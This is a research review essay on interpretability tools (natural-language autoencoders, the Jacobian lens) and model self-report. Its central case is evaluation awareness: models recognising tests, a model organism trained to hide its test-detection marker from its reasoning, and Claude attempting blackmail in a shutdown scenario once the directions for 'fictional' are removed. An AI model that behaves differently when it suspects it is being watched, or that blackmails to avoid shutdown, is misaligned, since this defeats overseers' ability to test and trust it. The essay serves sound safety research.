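For this reason, an NLA is most useful when its leads are easy to check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before any Russian appeared in the reply, and in one case before the question contained any obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, so they searched the data and found such pairs. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without trusting the NLA.

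## Signs that a model suspects it is being tested

Searching the training data settled the question about Russian, but it can't show whether Claude thinks a conversation is a test. A model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions it. Safety researchers badly want to detect this state, but they can't confirm that a model is in it during any particular conversation.

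### Why the state matters and why nobody can look it up

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. If Claude refrains because it has noticed that the scenario is invented, researchers learn little about what it would do if the threat were real.

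Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and laboratories count how often this happens. A falling count can mean either that a model notices fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

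The source of a conversation doesn't establish whether the model suspected a test either. A model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes try to trick a model as a tester would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking the model afterwards invites it to combine clues it hadn't combined while replying, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

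### Changing the suspicion to test the reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a form of construct validation. Nobody can observe Claude's suspicion that it is being tested, but researchers can make it more or less likely. If the NLA's descriptions track this suspicion, they should mention tests more often when suspicion is more likely.

From each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens in Claude's responses, excluding tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, and an automated grader judged whether the description showed awareness of being tested. They flagged the whole transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

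That agreement shows that the grader sorts descriptions much as people would, but not that the descriptions are true. The grading rule is also fairly generous. It excludes descriptions that merely identify a kind of task, such as an Indian chemistry exam, but it counts "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a benchmark of difficult science questions. A model can recognise that a question resembles one from a benchmark without believing that it is being tested.

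The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use of Claude Opus 4.6. Seven tested its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and nine tested its capabilities. On 10 of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that 16% of transcripts were flagged on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

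The highest rate that the researchers report for real use is 4%, or 2 flagged transcripts out of 50 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They treat this as a rough noise floor. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model suspects a test. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the NLA's output can mention tests because the conversation does.

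Next, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. They added this direction at every layer, with a strength of a tenth of an activation's typical length. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering away from it lowered that share, even on multiple-choice benchmarks where Claude never mentioned a test.

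Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about identifying a compound from laboratory data became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### Where the reading fell short

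On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than those in which Claude openly mentioned a test. This is probably partly due to sampling. If Claude's remark takes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't indicate awareness of a test either. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model states openly, so a transcript with no flags is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

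The percentages also aren't calibrated measures of how often Claude believes it is in a test, and they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If flags occurred independently, only about 0.6% of descriptions would need to show awareness to produce the 26% on SWE-bench Verified. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would then raise the figure to 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the reading only to compare evaluations or conditions, which seems right.

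### Suspicion or test-like wording?

Evaluations are worded differently from real conversations, so a reading that tracked the wording would pass some of these checks. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would respond to all three manipulations just as a belief would.

The objection is strongest against the comparison with real use and the rewriting, because both change the text. The casual version of the GPQA question lost its exam format and also gave Claude less reason to suspect a test, so either change could explain a drop in flags. Alarming subject matter alone doesn't seem to produce the flags, because the reading was low on real use generally, and the researchers had included real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round Claude's safeguards.

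Prompt format is a serious confound for probes of evaluation awareness. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests. When another model rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not formality.

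Devbunova then trained a probe on examples in which format no longer revealed the answer, and the error fell to 7.2%. This probe also classified every casually worded evaluation prompt as an evaluation. However, those prompts were opening lines from a single collection of test dialogues, and the probe had been trained on other lines from the same collection. It may have learned to recognise the collection, since an opening line gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The results may also not apply to a model as large as Opus, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models depend less on format.

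Steering is better evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers built the direction from a statement about testing, so it may represent the topic of testing without representing a belief that a test is under way. They also added it at the layer the NLA reads, so the NLA's text about testing may simply describe what they added. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs for a small open model could often name a concept that researchers had added to its activations.

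There is some evidence that such directions affect more than the topic. On three alignment evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 away from testing reduced both the NLA's flags and Claude's remarks about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering open models along the directions of evaluation-awareness probes made them mention tests more. The largest effect in one Olmo model was more than three times the largest effect in a bigger Olmo model.

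### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic has a second instrument that works quite differently. The *Jacobian lens*, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in an activation *h* affect the final layer, and averaged the results over positions in 1,000 texts:

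*J* = E[∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)], for positions *t*′ at or after *t*.

To read an activation, they compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)),

where norm rescales the result, *W* is the model's own table for converting final activations into scores for tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, and not only in the current text. Unlike an NLA, the lens doesn't write prose, so it can't invent a quotation or a chronicle. But it can only name concepts that fit into a single token.

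When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens related to artificiality, such as "simulation", "mock" and "testing", and removed their directions from Claude's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal. Claude explicitly recognized a test in 71% of runs without the removal and 3% with it. It attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs without the removal and 13 of 180 (7%) with it.

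The fall in explicit recognition follows partly from the method, because the lens defines these directions by their tendency to make Claude say such words. The blackmail is more informative because the choice of words didn't guarantee it. It suggests that recognising the scenario as artificial had been suppressing some bad behaviour. But the published comparison is with an unaltered model, so it doesn't show how much blackmail removing 28 unrelated directions would cause. Claude still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

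A related experiment used a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers find such features without reference to what the model is disposed to say. This one was active on hoax science papers and the blackmail prompt, and suppressing it cut explicit recognition from 28 of 50 runs to 10. This makes it less likely that the larger fall came only from blocking certain words.

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the lens into a score for evaluation awareness. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "bicycle" and "guitar". They then repeated the three checks on Opus 4.6:

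| Check | NLA | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 evaluations against real use | Above 5% on 10 | Above Claude Code on 12 and above Claude.ai on 10 |
| Steering on 6 evaluations | Moved as predicted on all 6 | Moved as predicted on all 6 |
| Realistic rewrites of 11 evaluations | Lower or equal on all 11 | Lower on all 11, clearly so on 8 |

The blackmail test had one of the highest lens scores, although the NLA had missed much of the model's awareness of being tested there. The two tools may therefore fail on different tests.

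### How much the agreement counts

Claude's guesses in the NLA's warm start could have taught the NLA to write about tests whenever a text looked like one. The lens was not trained on such guesses and comes from the model's own calculations, so its agreement with the NLA makes this explanation less likely and is evidence that the activations contain something related to tests.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that this something is suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues reused the NLA study's evaluations, transcripts, rewritten prompts and steered responses. If test-like wording explains the NLA's results, it could explain the lens's results too. The papers also share seven authors. A different group would probably have chosen different tests, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the data.

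The NLA and the lens score also agree less closely about individual positions than about averages. The NLA flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in a set of audit transcripts, and the lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 5% of the unflagged positions exceed would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. The NLA would have flagged only about 2% of the positions above that threshold.

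### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues, who work outside Anthropic, tested the lens on a model with a planted label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep both the symbol and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. When a prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, it added § to 99.7% of its replies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

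Unlike the rewriting experiment, this set-up could keep the exam format while changing what the model had reason to believe. Adding to the prompt that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate on MMLU to 0.1%. Adding that this *was* an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. The sign evidently doesn't depend on format alone, although the model could be following the statement in the prompt without forming anything like a suspicion.

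The label has limits, because the sign tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen had recognised as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected the intent behind a request (−0.09). The second kind of suspicion is closer to what matters in the blackmail test.

The researchers then used readings taken just before the model began to reason to predict which replies would contain the sign. Across four datasets, the lens score from Anthropic's work had a median AUROC of 0.531, close to guessing. The best of 22 lens scores reached 0.717 and the best of ten probes reached 0.661, but these figures are inflated because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results. They didn't test NLAs.

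Steering along one direction raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But as a probe for the state, the same direction did no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485. This weakens the case from Anthropic's steering experiment, because an NLA that responds reliably to an added direction may still miss suspicion that arises without one.

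Anthropic mostly compared averages between conditions, whereas Donnelly and colleagues tried to tell apart individual prompts within a dataset, so their poor predictions don't contradict Anthropic's results. An NLA might do better than the methods they tried, but for now its flags are better evidence about which evaluations seem artificial to Claude than about whether Claude suspected a test in any one conversation.

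## Reports of concepts inserted by researchers

A concept such as bread is easier to insert cleanly into a model than a suspicion, because nobody knows exactly how a model represents a suspicion. Researchers can find a direction for bread, add it to the model's activations and ask the model whether anything has changed. If the text never mentions bread and the model correctly reports a thought about bread, the report depends on something in the activations that a reader of the transcript could not see.

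### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. One trial works like this:

1. The model reads "Tell me about bread." Lindsey records its activation at one layer, at the last token before the reply, and does the same for many other words. The concept vector *v* is the activation for bread minus the average activation for the other words.
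2. A new conversation opens with a message from a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. The message explains that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and that the other half are controls.
3. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, *h* becomes *h* + α*v* at the chosen layer, from just before this question until the end of the reply.
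4. Another model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if the model reports a thought and names bread, or something very close to it, in that order.

The order matters because steering towards bread tends to make a model write about bread. A model that has already written the word could infer from its own reply that something was wrong, as any other reader could.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the injection layer and strength that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. The released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

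This design deals with the problem of the calendar and the season because the text before the reply is the same on injection and control trials. If the replies differ systematically, the injection must have caused the difference.

But an injected state can cause a correct report in an uninteresting way. Lindsey imagines stimulating whichever neurons make a model write "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as most replies would, and then write "love" because the stimulation made that word likely. The experiment therefore asks whether there is an injected thought at all, since a concept such as bread doesn't make "yes" a more natural answer than "no".

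Lindsey also tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" didn't increase the number of "yes" answers. Another possibility was that the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it write about the injected concept. One version of the prompt therefore invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

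The result depended heavily on explaining the set-up to the model. When researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injection. Even successful replies contain claims that the experiment can't confirm. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", which may just be how people write about intrusive thoughts.

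### Detecting something without reading it

To succeed in this experiment, a model must both answer "yes" and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately. They repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, inserting 821 concepts at several strengths in 15 layers of Qwen3-235B and 8 layers of Llama 3.1 405B. The detection and naming rates below exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong steering often produces.

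| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen's detection of injected concepts peaked at layer 30, and its naming of them peaked at layer 70. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". This seems to be Qwen's default word, since the model gives it a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word." Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess. They compare this with a well-known account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people explain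 their own behaviour after the fact with plausible stories.

The wrong guesses alone don't establish this, because the grader had instructions to be extremely lenient and may have counted some near misses as correct. That would leave mostly unrelated words among the errors. Three further experiments strengthen the case.

In the first, the model's opening reply to the researcher was the injected word ("Bread.") instead of "Ok." This improved naming more than detection at every layer. At layer 35, for example, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, whereas detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. In the second, the researchers stopped steering Qwen before it began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but from layer 50 onwards the model mentioned the concept much less often. In the third, the researchers measured how far into a reply the model's guesses appeared. Wrong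 guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35, possibly because steering takes time to shift the model from its default guess.

Lindsey had seen a hint of the same separation. Opus 4.1 also reported injected thoughts when Lindsey subtracted a concept vector instead of adding it, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern.

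On this account, when a model reports "I detect an injected thought about apples", its detection of an injected thought has some validity, but its identification of the thought as being about apples has almost none. The wording doesn't show this difference. Trusting the whole report because the first part has a good record would be the same mistake as believing an NLA's false details because its themes are usually right.

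### Could injection simply make "yes" more likely?

The controls that produced no false reports had no injection, so they can't show whether injection itself makes a model more likely to answer "yes". To test this, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked it about other things, keeping the same wording about trials and controls. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen claimed in 29% of its replies to feel that it had hands, and it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it did either of these, but 16% to 29% is a fairer baseline than 0%.

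Lederman and Mahowald also asked each model whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model, whose conversation it could read. At many layers, injected models answered "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At early layers, Qwen answered "yes" much more often about itself, but prompt length explained much of this gap. Prompts about Qwen itself produced equally few reports when they were as long as the prompts about the other model. This result led Lederman and Mahowald to give up their earlier interpretation of the gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state.

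*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post that tests 14 open models, offers an account in which the model detects nothing. It measures the answer by the log odds

*L* = log(*P*(yes) / *P*(no)),

which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely. According to the post, injection disturbs the model and makes its output more random, which pulls *L* towards 0 on any question. A confident "no" becomes a less confident one, and sometimes a "yes". The vector is still active during the reply, so the model then names the injected concept because that word has become more probable.

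This would explain why Lindsey's control found no general tendency towards "yes". Suppose injection raises *L* by 4 on every question. If *L* starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. If *L* starts at −4 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability rises from 1.8% to 50%.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly this in Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, *L* rose by 3.19 on the question about an injected thought and by 3.22 on factual questions with the answer "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so a "yes" from this model was not evidence that it had detected the injection.

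The post's results are more mixed. On average over the 14 models, injection raised *L* by almost the same amount for both kinds of question, with a difference of 0.013. But in some models the difference was large, and its direction varied, such as +4.14 for one small Qwen model and −2.83 for a larger one. The confidence of the original answer did predict the shift, with injection moving more confident answers further towards 0. The post also reports results for reversed questions, such as whether this was a control trial and whether the Earth is round. If injection pulls every answer towards uncertainty, it should now make "yes" less likely on both. Some models behaved this way but others didn't, and the post describes the result as noisy.

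In its other main test, a mismatch test, the prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought about oceans. The injected vector is for oceans in one condition and for something unrelated, such as masquerades, in another. A model that could read the content of its state should answer "yes" more readily when the vector is for oceans. The mismatch gap is the average shift in *L* when question and vector match, minus the average shift when they don't. This gap was not significantly different from zero in any of the 14 models.

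This is good evidence that a "yes" answer doesn't depend on the content of the injection. But it doesn't favour randomness over Lederman and Mahowald's account, because a model that detected only that something was unusual would also answer "yes" in both conditions.

Other evidence suggests that randomness isn't the whole explanation. Pulling *L* towards 0 can make "yes" at most as likely as "no". But in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B reported 97% of injections of the concept "trees" and none of those for "monuments". Lederman and Mahowald also measured the odds of "yes" in the layers after the injection. On the question about injected thoughts, injection greatly raised these odds, even when the model went on to answer "no". On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", it mostly lowered the odds or left them unchanged.

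### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can better rule out a bias towards "yes" by asking a question that doesn't have a yes-or-no answer. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They repeated each set with the injection in every position, so the text was constant and any preference for a particular number averaged out. Neither a push towards "yes" nor a general increase in randomness can make a model choose the right sentence more often than chance.

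The model that had failed the yes-or-no test chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When the researchers injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both abilities depended on injecting at early layers, and performance was close to chance for injections from about the tenth of the 32 layers onward.

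This test is limited because the model has to choose a sentence even if it detects nothing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added "none" as an answer. Its three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, chose the correct position out of ten in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, averaged over several ways of labelling the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. The accuracy on injected trials is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Putting the concept's name in the text instead of injecting it didn't produce the same answers, and injecting random directions of the same length left accuracy below chance.

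Locating an injection may nevertheless require very little of a model. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 3 32B through training, using copies its developers had published from every stage. The model had to say which of nine sentences contained an injected vector four times as long as a typical activation, a task where guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activation at the last token.

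| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random parameters | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An untrained network already carries a trace of the location to the end of the text. As with the feature labels that scored well on random networks, the untrained model is a baseline for what the architecture provides without training. The trained model still has to turn that trace into the right number, but it doesn't need any general ability to inspect its own computation.

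OLMo's success also conflicts with Zou and colleagues' result for random directions. Half of the injections in Rubin and colleagues' experiment were random, so OLMo must have located at least 79% of the random ones to be right 89.6% of the time overall. The difference may come from injection strength, or from altering whole sentences at the first layer. Moving the injection to a slightly later layer cut OLMo's accuracy to 37.7%, so a model's accuracy at locating injections means little without the injection settings.

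### Signals that don't reach the answer

The probe in the middle row of that table was almost always right, while the model's own answers were about as accurate as guessing. Several other studies have found information about an injection inside models whose answers deny detecting one.

Macar and colleagues used features found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how Gemma 3 27B answers whether a concept has been injected. One group of features, which they call gates, is active when nothing has been injected and pushes the model towards "no". An injection activates many other features in the next few layers, each sensitive to its own range of directions, and these reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the leading gates to their usual values during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates values from an injected trial without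 injecting anything, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

This mechanism partly resembles the entropy account. Many of the gates are active on negative answers in general, so turning them down could weaken a "no" to other questions too. But the mechanism isn't just noise, and a single direction that favours "yes" can't fully explain it. For some pairs of concepts, the model detected an injection along the difference between them and also along the exact opposite, even though if one of these injections pushed the model toward "yes" along such a direction, the other would push it away.

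Naming the inserted concept was largely separate from detecting it. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it detected a thought and left the model to complete the name, resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Gemma's training appears to make it report injected concepts less often. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and many of these models also deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, using a lower injection strength than in the gate experiment. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a small set of trained numbers to one layer raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false reports.

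Training seems to have created both the ability to detect injections and some of the reluctance to report them. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it read the first exchange of a conversation, and removed the injection before asking about it. A language model stores some of its calculations for earlier tokens, so the injection could affect the later answer only through those stored values. When they asked a plain question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they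 added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

To see what happened inside the model, the researchers converted the activation at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in both of their larger models.

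Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the concepts in shuffled order and examined the probability of each number near the end of the network. The result carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification. This method identified "programming" correctly almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

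This looks like evidence against the view that detection ignores content. It also avoids the objection that an active steering vector makes the model say the word, since the vector was no longer active when the model answered, and the answer was a number. But Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist without playing any part in detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and they could identify the concept best under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance.

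Zou and colleagues show most directly that a model can represent the correct answer without reporting it. In the models they studied, one small group of components influences whether the model reports any position, and another helps select which position it reports. When the researchers reset the first group to the state it has without an injection, the models often answered "none", even though the second group still represented the correct position.

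### What a denial is worth

The physicist Victor Godet was surprised to find that even small models could locate an injection, and he suggests that the main difficulty may be putting the detection into words. If so, a report rate of 20% depends on both how often the injection had a detectable effect and how readily the model answers "yes" to that particular question. The injection may therefore have had a detectable effect in more than 20% of trials.

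The second factor can vary widely. Across Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 24 prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from about 50% to 84%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included a long passage of meaningless filler. Falsely telling the model that researchers had retrained it worked about as well as telling it the truth, so its answers apparently didn't depend on the kind of change made. No prompt helped every model. The document that helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen lowered the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

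A denial is therefore weak evidence. If a model reports 20% of injections and never reports one falsely, and half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Making a model more likely to report injections can also make its reports less reliable. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contained an injection, fewer than 1% of Gemma's reports would be correct, given its detection and false-positive rates after the removal of its refusal direction.

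A probe may work better than asking the model if the aim is only to detect an injection. Self-reports would be more valuable for states that have no probe, but nobody has tested the reports on those states.

### From injected states to natural ones

Reports of injected concepts would be more useful if they showed that a model can report its ordinary states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give a reason to doubt that they do. Every injection in Lindsey's design also makes the model's state unusual, so a correct "yes" could be a response to the injected concept or only to the unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

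Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct reports and very few false ones. Both also reported injected thoughts on trials where only the prompt was odd. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

This is a failure of discriminant validity. The answers may track something real that isn't specific to interventions on the activations. Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model represents its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. Such a rule would still suit someone who wants only an instrument, as long as it kept working. Zou and colleagues count a report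 of an anomaly as introspection if the internal change causes the report and the model doesn't merely translate the change into an answer.

Anomaly detection is a poor basis for reporting natural states, though. Lindsey suggests that a model may detect an injection by computing whether its activations fit the rest of the context. Such a mechanism could detect a thought of bread injected into an unrelated conversation, but it would normally miss a state that the conversation itself produced, such as a low mood after a sad story, because that state fits the context.

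When a state arises naturally from the input, the model may also, once again, be inferring its report from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model was given sentences labelled according to its own activations and had to label new ones. Classifiers given only the model's initial representation of the input words did as well as the model or better, so success at the task doesn't show that the model had access to those activations. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

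Another of Lindsey's experiments is the closest to ordinary use, since users can write part of a Claude model's reply themselves and sometimes do so to get round its safeguards. Lindsey wrote the single word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model more often claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier state, not only on how odd the word looked in context.

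In normal conversation, a model might well check whether a word matches an earlier plan, and the question didn't mention injected thoughts. But the effect was greatest at a layer just over halfway through the model, and injecting at the layer that worked best for reporting thoughts had no effect. Lindsey's simplest explanation is that models have several narrow mechanisms, each suited to one kind of question. If so, reliable reports of injected concepts would be evidence about only one of those mechanisms, and every other kind of self-report would need to be tested separately.

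## A model's explanations of its own behaviour

When someone asks a chatbot why it did something, a good answer would name the cause. *Would this change your answer?* describes a mistake whose cause researchers could find by experiment. Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and 26 of its 30 replies gave the wrong range for the function's results. The input names suggest a maximum and a minimum, but the function's arithmetic doesn't treat them that way. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies. Gemma would have been right to blame the original names, but a programmer who had seen only the code and the mistake might have guessed the same thing.

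### People and onlookers

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before chatbots existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments on how well people explain their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen by the quality of the fabric and, when asked, denied that position had mattered.

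In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, some of which made particular answers to later questions more likely. For example, "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The participants guessed which words had affected their answers, and Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to predict which words would. The outsiders' predictions were unrelated to the real effects but agreed closely with the participants' guesses. The participants were apparently applying the same common-sense theories as everyone else, rather than observing what had influenced them.

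The outsiders suggest a measure for models. Ask a model and an outside observer the same questions about the model's behaviour, give the observer the same evidence, and compute

margin = the model's accuracy − the observer's accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a hint from the user, and is asked each time whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Rerunning the questions without the hints shows that it was right about 70 of them. But a second model, the observer, read the same 100 conversations and was also right about 70, perhaps because hints tend to matter on hard questions and both models can recognise a hard question. The first model's margin over the observer is zero, so its 70% accuracy is no evidence that it used anything beyond the text. If the observer had been right about only 55, the margin would be 15 points, all of it from questions on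 which the two disagreed. For example, they might disagree on 25 questions, with the first model right about 20 and the observer right about 5.

A positive margin is evidence of *privileged access*, the ability to report on oneself better than an equally informed observer could. Subtracting the observer's score removes the part of the result that has another source, as meta-*d′* does for confidence ratings. A report with a margin of zero can be useful, since it is still right 70% of the time and asking the model may take little effort. But it adds little for someone who already has the observer's answer. A tie also doesn't prove that the model lacks access to its own state, because the text may reveal the same information to the observer. If the tie is at low accuracy, as it was for Nisbett and Wilson's participants and outsiders, the report is close to useless.

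### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this comparison on models that are now several generations old. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about itself, trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama, and then tested both on new sets of questions. They also swapped the two models' roles.

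| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% | 16.7 points |
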